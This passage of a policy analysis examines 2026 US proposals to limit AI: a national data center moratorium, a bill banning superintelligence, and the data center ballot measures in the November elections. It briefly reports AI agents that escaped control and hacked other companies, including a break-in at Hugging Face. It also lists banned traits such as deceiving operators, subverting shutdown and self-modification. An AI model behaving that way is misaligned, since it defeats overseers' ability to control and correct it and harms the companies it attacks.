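The moratorium would let existing data centers keep running. A company could train its next frontier model in them and release it without needing permission. If it ran short of computing power, it could shift machines from serving customers to training, and its researchers could keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. The moratorium is therefore at most an indirect limit on frontier AI. It would slow the growth of computing power, which would probably slow frontier AI, but it would not stop or set conditions on any particular model.

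Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez clearly had superintelligence in mind. Their bill's findings quote the October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting it and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". But six of the ten warnings that open the findings are about jobs, the operative sections never mention superintelligence, and Sanders did not propose banning it until September.

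The monitoring rules also have little to do with frontier AI. The energy secretary would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas. The bill lists eleven kinds of information for the reports, including water use, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and subsidies. Congress would not learn from any of them which models a company was training or how capable they were.

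The bill would also require the commerce secretary to block sales of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. This would make it harder for American companies to avoid the moratorium by building abroad. But Congress has not passed such laws, and few if any other countries have a full set, so the ban would at first cover allies such as Britain and Japan as well as China. The bill does not specify that the export ban ends with the moratorium, so each country would have to pass its own laws to qualify.

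### What would end the halt

The moratorium has no fixed length. It would continue until one or more new laws met eight conditions and one of those laws explicitly said that the moratorium was over. For example, Congress might pass a strict frontier safety law that barred any company from training or releasing a model more capable than today's best until federal inspectors had confirmed that the company could control it. The moratorium would still continue unless all eight conditions were met and a law explicitly said it was over. The same would be true if Congress passed a law that protected workers from replacement by AI and paid the public a share of AI profits but did not address safety.

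| What the new laws must do | Would the frontier safety law do it? | Would the jobs and wealth law do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the government review and approve AI products before release | Partly | No |
| Prevent AI from displacing workers | No | Yes |
| Share AI companies' wealth with the American people | No | Yes |
| Keep new data centers from raising utility bills | No | No |
| Keep them from worsening climate change or harming the environment | No | No |
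| Let affected communities approve or reject them | No | No |
| Deny them government subsidies | No | No |
| Make sure they create union jobs with strong labor standards | No | No |
| Explicitly end the moratorium | Only if Congress added this | Only if Congress added this |

The frontier safety law would not end the moratorium. It might not satisfy the bill's safety condition, which requires a review of AI products in general. A law on frontier models would not cover an ordinary program for screening job applicants. Even if the country had stricter controls on superintelligence than the bill requires, a company still could not build a data center for reading X-rays.

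The jobs and wealth law alone would not end the moratorium either. This protects people whose main concern is extinction, because Congress could not lift it by compensating workers if nobody reviewed the models.

The protection is political rather than legal, though. One Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws, so legislators could pass a law on electricity bills, add a sentence repealing the moratorium and ignore the other conditions. The full list would matter only if enough members refused to vote for repeal until Congress had met every condition.

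Tying the demands together has advantages for a limit on frontier AI. An environmental group, a union of office workers and a researcher worried about extinction would all have a reason to defend the same halt, because it is not supposed to end until all their demands are met. The conditions are also very hard to meet. A law that truly prevented AI from displacing workers could take Congress many years, and someone who wants AI development to go more slowly might welcome that delay.

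Combining these conditions in one bill also has drawbacks. A senator who favors government review of new models but opposes redistributing AI companies' wealth would have to vote against the whole bill. A company would have less reason to accept strict safety rules if accepting them did not allow it to build again. Some conditions may be impossible to meet in full, because almost any large building does some harm to the environment, so opponents can call the pause a permanent ban. None of the conditions requires anyone to have learned how to control a superintelligence, and a new agency that reviewed products with poor tests could arguably satisfy the safety condition.

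Sanders has since tried to meet the condition on wealth through another bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a federal fund would own part of the major AI companies, and Sanders estimated that it would be worth about $7 trillion and pay every American a $1,000 dividend. The dividend might work against the moratorium, because people who received it each year would have a financial reason to want AI companies to grow.

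### Objections from Democrats, unions and industry

Some of the bluntest criticism came from Democrats. On the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, Mark Warner, who had cosponsored two of Hawley's AI bills, called a moratorium "idiocy". Deseret News (2026) reported that he thought it would give China an advantage and that AI's development could not be reversed. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, wrote that "a moratorium is China First", according to Fox News. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question.

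One of the sponsors' two replies about China, given in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), was that the export ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet. This overstates what the ban would do. Like Bannon's quarantine, it would leave China free to build with its own chips, while American construction would stop completely. Warner's objection is therefore serious for a long halt, but it is weaker for a short one, because American companies would keep all the computing power they already had.

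When a reporter asked Ocasio-Cortez about China, she said that once companies were providing their own energy, investing in infrastructure and no longer free riding on the public, "then we can continue to develop and explore this technology", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*. Her answer makes the pause sound less threatening to American competitiveness, but her terms would meet only a few of the bill's conditions and did not include reviewing AI for safety.

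Construction unions object to the moratorium because their members build data centers. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation representing more than 3 million workers, has been one of the projects' most vocal supporters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The main electricians' union has urged its members to oppose bans, MultiState reported. Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Fortune (2026) that communities should ask the companies for what they need, such as millions of dollars for schools, instead of giving "a blunt 'no'".

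The bill would require any data center built after the halt to create union jobs at prevailing wages, but an electrician who lost work during the halt would have to wait for Congress to meet every other condition first. NABTU (2026), the building trades federation, had already endorsed a different bill by Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, which would set worker protections for data center construction without stopping it. But about half a dozen leaders of other unions stood with Sanders in April when he called for the moratorium. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) described a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers. A halt threatens the jobs of workers who build data centers, but white-collar workers may lose their jobs to the AI that runs in them.

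The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, warned of lost computing capacity, jobs and tax revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), said companies should not pass their costs on to ordinary customers, but he called a national halt "blunt". He preferred to make developers pay for the extra power. That is a good answer to anger about electricity bills, but it does not address fears about what companies will train with the electricity.

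### Support and status

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026, with no cosponsors. It went to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows no action since. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. That bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose top Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, called for a national moratorium the day it was introduced. In *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, Siegel (2026) counted him among the policy's highest-ranking supporters.

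As the idea gained supporters, its connection with superintelligence weakened. In March, Sanders's office said that the bill would keep companies from releasing products that threaten "the future of humanity". In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) repeated that sentence but replaced the quoted phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". The change may mean little, because the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) kept the original wording and Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm" in the June release. However, the change is consistent with what she said about China.

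Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, went further in August, calling for a moratorium in his state. He would lift it for any project that did not raise bills, cause pollution or involve secret deals with developers. OpenAI could meet these conditions without limiting what models it trains.

Support grew again after the November elections, in which data centers were a major issue. Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium before they lost their majority, though it is unclear whether he would accept Sanders's conditions on wealth and unions. On November 17, McGovern and several other current and incoming House Democrats called for passing the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill at a Food & Water Watch event. They talked mostly about costs and the environment, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Chellie Pingree of Maine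 complained of a strained power grid, dirty air and water, and high energy prices.

Republicans have tried to deal with electricity prices separately. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act that would make technology companies pay for the power plants and other infrastructure their data centers need. Trump said he would sign it, but the Senate blocked the bill, and Husted blamed Democrats. If it had passed, many people who want a moratorium would have had less reason to keep asking for one, and Congress would have done nothing about frontier AI.

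Both moratorium bills will expire on January 3. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Pallone would normally become chairman of the committee that took no action on the House bill. But a new bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, where Fetterman and other Democrats oppose the idea. Trump, who wants more data centers, could also veto it.

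## The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), and they released the full text on September 23. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI, and create a federal department to write the rules under which that work could resume. It would restrict the models themselves, whereas under the data center moratorium a company could still train any model on the computers it already had.

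Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Bannon had signed a call for one the previous October, but he holds no office. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House. He complained that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

### The definition of superintelligence

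The bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first is a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The second is one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Sanders and Casar had started with a broader ban. Their early one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

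Dropping the word "match" narrowed the ban considerably. Researchers often use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that equals human reasoning, and "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban as Sanders and Casar first described it might have covered Astra. Under the final wording, prosecutors would have to show that Astra surpassed people in most domains.

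A court might still have to decide which people to compare an AI system with. The Future of Life Institute's definition requires AI to outperform all humans. Today's models already outperform the average adult at many written tasks, so a judge who used the average adult as the standard would find a violation much sooner than one who used the leading expert in each field.

The second definition doesn't require general ability, so a system that excelled only at designing viruses could meet it. Officials couldn't safely test whether a model could disempower humanity by letting it try, so they would have to judge from lesser abilities, such as whether it can copy itself to another computer or talk a person into breaking a rule.

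In public, the sponsors define superintelligence differently than their bill does. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described it as AI so powerful that people can't control it or turn it off. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released by his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders described a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Both descriptions involve loss of control, but the first definition in the bill doesn't require it, so the bill would ban a system that did most things better than people even if it obeyed every order.

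That makes the ban easier to enforce, because prosecutors would not have to prove that an AI would escape. The ban is also stricter than the one in the October 2025 statement, which included conditions for ending it. The Sanders-Casar ban is permanent, so even if researchers found a reliable method of control, Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could use it.

### The six precursor characteristics

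Once superintelligence exists, it might be too late to enforce a ban on it. The bill would therefore also prohibit systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason counted six such characteristics in a critical analysis of the bill published on November 19. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This is plainly aimed at recursive self-improvement, although the bill uses that term only once and does not define it.

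Another precursor is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. When they announced the bill, the sponsors also said the ban would cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

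Any one of these traits would be enough to make a system illegal, though some are more closely connected to superintelligence than others. An AI that can do AI research might help build a smarter successor within months. But an AI that can help a terrorist make nerve gas is dangerous even if it is far from superintelligence.

Deception is the hardest trait on the list to define. There is good reason to prohibit it, because a model that deceives the people testing it could hide every other trait. But almost any chatbot can write a convincing fake email if a user asks for one, so a rule that covered deception on request would outlaw ordinary writing tools. A rule that covered only models that deceive their own operators would be much narrower, and testers would have to catch a model doing something it was trying to conceal.

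According to Reason, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, including deploying it only within a company. Unlike Hawley's testing bill or the approval rule Bannon requested, this one would have made it illegal for OpenAI even to possess the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The ban on possession could affect people who never trained a model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a university laboratory that downloaded a model would possess any prohibited traits it had. The ban could also affect safety researchers who deliberately build deceptive models to learn how to detect them. The new department would need a way to let that research continue, because its own rules would depend on the results.

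### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley's testing bill and the FRONTIER Act. Today's leading models almost certainly exceed the lower threshold. Stan reported that the pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

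After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, much as a national bank needs a federal charter to open. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Officials could refuse that approval, which they could not do under Hawley's testing bill.

Both conditions for ending the pause concern AI regulation, whereas the moratorium's eight conditions would also make companies wait for Congress to deal with electricity bills and union jobs. But neither of the pause's conditions requires anyone to know how to control a more capable system. A department could write weak rules, approve a company's plans and let the company continue much as before.

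The first condition may be harder to meet than it looks. Few federal agencies ever fill every position, so a court might have to decide how many vacancies a "fully staffed" department could have. The president would also have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and Congress would have to fund the department.

Most proposals to limit frontier AI, including Hawley's testing bill and the FRONTIER Act, would achieve little if the responsible officials did nothing. The Sanders-Casar pause would instead stay in place if the responsible department did nothing, so companies would have a reason to want a working regulator. A president who opposed the pause could still get around it by quickly hiring people who would write lax rules, or by telling prosecutors to leave violators alone. Executives might not want to rely on that leniency, because the next president could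 reverse it.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems from development onward, with advice from a board of AI experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The power to destroy a superintelligence would be useful only if officials found it while it was still on computers that its developer controlled.

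People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term Sanders and Casar compared with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors called "the corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves a business or revokes its right to operate. Unlike the penalties in Hawley's liability bills, these would apply before any harm occurred.

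Reason objected that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means going ahead despite a serious risk that you know about. An engineer who had no idea that a model could hack would probably be safe, but one who had seen the test results and carried on would not. There is a good argument for this standard, because the 1986 hacking statute requires proof of intent, which makes it very hard to use against OpenAI. But it is harsh to threaten someone with 20 years in prison for ignoring a risk when the law doesn't make clear which systems it forbids.

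### The sponsors' rhetoric and the bill's text

The bill's promoters use the language of populism. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the bill is meant "to stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) reports that Casar said earlier in the year that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" who stand with working people against a few billionaires.

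*Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes an August letter in which he and 18 other members of Congress asked Speaker Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. They wrote that advanced models endangered Americans' safety and that AI could displace millions of workers.

The bill includes very little of this fusion. Its one-page summary contains no provision on jobs, children or the sharing of wealth, and neither Roll Call nor *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) mentions one in the final version. The sponsors have put their economic demands into other bills. In June, Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund, to be paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Casar has a separate bill to tax AI and spend the money on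 workers and communities, according to his office.

Sanders and Casar blame the oligarchs for several problems, but their bill addresses only one of them. A senator who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone but opposes a wealth fund could consistently vote for this bill, but would have to reject the moratorium that Sanders introduced six months earlier. A union would gain much less from the bill, because it would delay AI that could do more of its members' jobs but let employers keep replacing people with the AI they already had.

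The summer's incidents probably helped Sanders make his case on the issue of control alone. When he proposed the moratorium in March, he could cite only experts' forecasts and some laboratory findings. By September he and Casar could point to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. On a call with reporters on September 23, Sanders warned of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and of damage to democratic institutions and the financial system.

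Sanders and Casar also presented the ban as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely and they lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar wrote that none of the three had done anything meaningful to keep its promise. The companies had promised to stop only under those conditions, but after the break-ins they would have trouble arguing that their safeguards were adequate.

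### Testing the bill on a current model

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But Del Schlangen argued in Reason that it would outlaw the leading models people already use, and cited the sponsors' own statements as evidence.

Schlangen's main example is Anthropic, whose researchers use the company's models to help develop new ones. In early November the testing group METR estimated that these models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The table shows how the bill's rules would apply to a leading model that a company uses to help develop new ones.

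| Rule | Would the model fall under it? |
|---|---|
| Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Probably not, if the comparison is with the best people |
| Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | No evidence that it could |
| Could automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, by the sponsors' account |
| Could get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, by the sponsors' account |
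| Took 10²⁵ or more operations to train | Almost certainly |

The answer on AI research depends partly on what "greatly" means. METR estimates that the pace of improvement has about doubled, and AI accounts for more than half of the increase. Without AI, the new pace would be less than 1.5 times the old one, instead of about 2 times, so on these figures AI has sped up progress by at least a third. A prosecutor could argue that this greatly accelerates research. A defense lawyer could reply that a third is useful but not great, and that faster progress on tests is not the same as faster research.

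Schlangen pointed out that the bill puts no such qualifier on "automate". If a system must automate the whole research process, today's models probably fall outside the ban, since Hobbhahn expected full automation to take up to two more years. But if automating a large part is enough, a model that writes code and runs experiments already qualifies. In their press release of September 23, Sanders and Casar said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Courts don't treat a press release as law, but these statements closely match two of the six precursors, and Schlangen was right to take the sponsors at their word.

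On that reading, the precursor rule is much harsher than the pause. Companies would have to withdraw their best models from customers and stop using them internally. The department could later charter other advanced systems, but only if they had none of the six traits. Probably none of today's leading models would qualify.

The department could supervise the removal of the traits instead, although some of them are hard to separate from abilities that people want. A programmer who can find a security hole to fix it can also use it to break in. Much of AI research is programming and mathematics, so a model that could no longer speed it up would probably be a poor assistant to software engineers.

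The sponsors may want the ban to cover today's frontier models. Casar said in September that Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", and he may think those models fit that description. The ban would still leave weaker AI alone, as he promised. But many people would understand a ban on superintelligence as a ban on something that doesn't exist yet, and they might feel misled if it took away a product they used every day.

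Schlangen also objected in principle to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is less convincing, because governments already ban unlicensed possession of plutonium without waiting for someone to build a bomb. That rule works well, however, because inspectors can identify and weigh plutonium. They have no comparable way to measure whether a trait "could lead to" superintelligence.

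Better drafting could fix some of this. Congress could prohibit AI that carries out nearly all of a research project without human direction, and have the department set the tests for that ability. The threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but an engineer could tell whether a model crossed it. In November Casar said he would also like a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement alone. When an interviewer asked how that would work, he referred to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, so the narrower bill would need a clearer definition too.

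### Innovation and China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, criticized the bill on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He said that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, at a time when politicians were constantly talking about affordability.

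Castro spoke before the sponsors had published the bill's text, and his description fits some parts of it better than others. The ban on superintelligence would still allow AI considerably better than today's. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and a program that reads X-rays usually needs far less computing than the pause's threshold. But a hospital hoping for a better general model next year would have to wait, and the pause has no deadline.

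The objection that the bill would hurt innovation is strongest against the precursor rule. A model with enough knowledge of viruses to design a vaccine may also be able to help someone design a weapon. If developers could not separate the two abilities, the bill would force them to give up both. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, as Hinton has, might readily accept that loss, while someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would think patients were dying for no benefit. The dispute between Castro and the sponsors therefore depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is, which his statement about medicine and prices does not address.

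Sanders and Casar also had to answer the objection about China, in the same week that Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. The day before they released the bill's text, Trump had told the United Nations, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." The bill would require the AI department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary also includes coordination with allies and policies such as export controls. The American ban and pause would take effect even if none of these were in place.

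Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He answered that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against self-regulation, though it doesn't help much with senators who would support regulating the industry but fear that China will overtake it.

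Sanders gave a better answer when he told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Americans and Chinese could do the same. The comparison supports a treaty but not pausing before the talks. In their 1987 agreement, Reagan and Gorbachev both gave up missiles and let the other side's inspectors verify it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the United States would already have paused when talks began, so Xi would have less reason to make concessions.

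Sanders could reply that a country with a large lead has time to wait, and Trump himself says that America is ahead of China "by a lot". A government that had banned superintelligence at home might also be more credible when it asked other countries to do the same. But although Congress can order a department to pursue a treaty, it can't make a reluctant president agree to one.

On the day of the bill's release, Ro Khanna, who had appeared with Sanders at Stanford in February, called for something more modest, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". He did so as the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party. The two countries could sign such an agreement without banning anything, and a later ban would also need inspections.

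### Endorsements and Democratic alternatives

Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Cappelletti. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, thought that superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said, speaking only for himself, that the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Employees have little to gain from supporting a ban on their employers' central project, so their statements are hard to dismiss as advertising, though they don't show what most of their colleagues believe.

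Some campaigners who share the sponsors' worry did not back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but said his group wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for Trump and Xi to make an "enforceable, verifiable" deal on AI. Steinhauser's hesitation should worry the sponsors more than Castro's opposition, because they can't expect to persuade a skeptical Senate if they haven't persuaded an organization that exists to warn people about advanced AI.

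The public may be easier to persuade. The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal within a week of its announcement, and more than two-thirds supported the pause and the ban, according to Common Dreams. Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and few of those voters could have heard the case against the bill. Support might fall if AI companies told voters that the ban would take away a model they liked.

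Other Democrats have preferred milder bills, usually with a Republican cosponsor. On the day Sanders and Casar made their announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, but it would not limit frontier AI. Common Dreams noted that the guidelines would be voluntary.

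A bill by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, deals with the same ability as the first precursor. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a release from his office, the bill would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. If a model began to speed up research dramatically, the monitoring would alert the government, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would make the model illegal. Officials could not enforce a ban on self-improving AI without such monitoring.

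The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, goes further. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The secretary of homeland security could order them to use it on a system capable of catastrophic harm. This is a frontier limit, and far more politicians could support it than would vote for a permanent ban. But a kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and Sanders and Casar said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

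Lori Trahan's approach relies on outside checking. Her first draft with Jay Obernolte already provided for company safety frameworks and independent organizations to verify them, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Under its successor, the FRONTIER Act, the government would intervene when it found an imminent danger, while Sanders and Casar would make companies stop until the government let them continue.

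Democrats with presidential ambitions have also chosen regulation over a ban. Cappelletti reported that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland released a plan to regulate AI the day before Sanders and Casar published the text of their bill. A few days earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom of California had ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both can say they take the danger seriously without defending a pause.

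Neither Cappelletti nor Roll Call named any cosponsors when the Sanders-Casar bill came out, and Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Sanders had tried to build support the week before by bringing in experts to brief his colleagues. If he and Casar reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, it will face the same obstacles in the Senate and at the White House as their allies' moratorium on data centers.

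## The November 2026 elections and what voters wanted

Sanders and Casar's bill was still in committee when Americans voted on November 3, 2026. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side that wanted fewer data centers won 40 of them. A month later, Sanders cited the local votes in a speech calling for a ban on superintelligence, which none of the measures had dealt with.

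### What the ballot measures said

Opponents of data centers won 46 of 47 votes in 2026, 40 of them on November 3 and six earlier in the year, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. On November 3, voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them. In the other 13 wins that day, voters rejected proposals that opponents were against, such as a rezoning that would have let a developer build. News reports often overstate the number of restrictions passed by putting it at 46 of 47, as Giella did in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

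| Measure on the November 3 ballot | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for instance on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centers | 2 | Passed |
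| Non-binding statement in favor of data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Failed |
| Terms for a village's talks with a data center company | 1 | Failed |
| Review of certain developments, including data centers | 1 | Failed |

Opponents lost only the measure in the last row, in Harwood, North Dakota. Of their 40 wins, 21 were in Ohio. A measure usually reaches a local ballot because a company wants to build nearby or because residents have already organized, so these towns were not a fair sample of the country. Opponents might have won by smaller margins elsewhere, or lost.

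Most of the binding measures dealt with land, size or money. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres or uses over 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a vote if a data center proposed for one site costs more than $450 million. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centers must give the community financial guarantees to receive certain tax incentives. Once a company has met these rules, they don't limit how many chips it can install in its data center or which AI models it can train there.

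None of the measures is therefore a limit on frontier AI itself. They would slow it even less than the national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want, because a company that one town turns away can try another. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, but a developer needs only a few counties to agree.

Reporters mostly attributed the results to local concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed energy bills, land use, local control and AI's effect on the economy. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasized utility costs and pollution, and connected the votes to a years-long fight by Black environmental organizers. These explanations fit the measures well. Perry's guarantee, for example, might satisfy taxpayers who feared paying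 for someone else's project, but it doesn't address fears of extinction.

Worry about jobs is harder to detect. Blocking a data center in Ohio won't save a paralegal in Chicago from automation, and it takes work away from local electricians. But voters who were angry at AI companies over jobs had few other ways to show it. Someone who feared superintelligence would probably also have voted for a data center ban, since no measure addressed that fear directly. The results would look much the same whether fear of superintelligence was widespread or no voter had ever heard of it.

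### Races in Texas and Michigan

The issue also came up in larger races, including the one for governor of Texas. In September the Republican incumbent, Greg Abbott, announced a moratorium on approving data center projects and said that "Texans must come first". His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to "end data center madness" with her own immediate moratorium, lasting until the legislature could pass "real protections". Her campaign called Abbott's version "a scam" on its website and said he would probably lift it right after the election. Hinojosa won, and Texas had lifted the moratorium by November 27, as Hawking reported in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (2026).

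Both candidates had offered voters a pause, so Hinojosa's victory doesn't show how many Texans wanted one. Abbott's September announcement may be better evidence of public opinion, because it suggests that a sitting Republican governor did not want to face voters without a moratorium. Hinojosa takes office in January, and Democrats also won the Texas House, so she may get the protections she asked for. Neither candidate's pause would have restricted which models a company could train.

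Limits on frontier AI came closer to being an issue in Michigan's Senate race. The winner, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, has backed proposals similar to Sanders's pause on advanced AI and ban on superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026). His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had supported a data center moratorium, according to a Washington Examiner report reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. Voters therefore chose between two critics of data centers, only one of whom also favored strict limits on frontier AI.

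El-Sayed's position on superintelligence evidently did not stop him from winning Michigan, a closely divided state, but it is much less clear that it helped him. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so a Democrat who had never mentioned superintelligence might have won Michigan too. By Bonatesta's count, the party had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures by November 5.

### The committees' money

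Investors in AI companies and the companies' critics both spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Public First, the other leading network, supports regulation. Sledge (2026) analyzed both networks' federal campaign records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

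The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. About two-fifths of that, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, in his run for Congress in the state's 12th district. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

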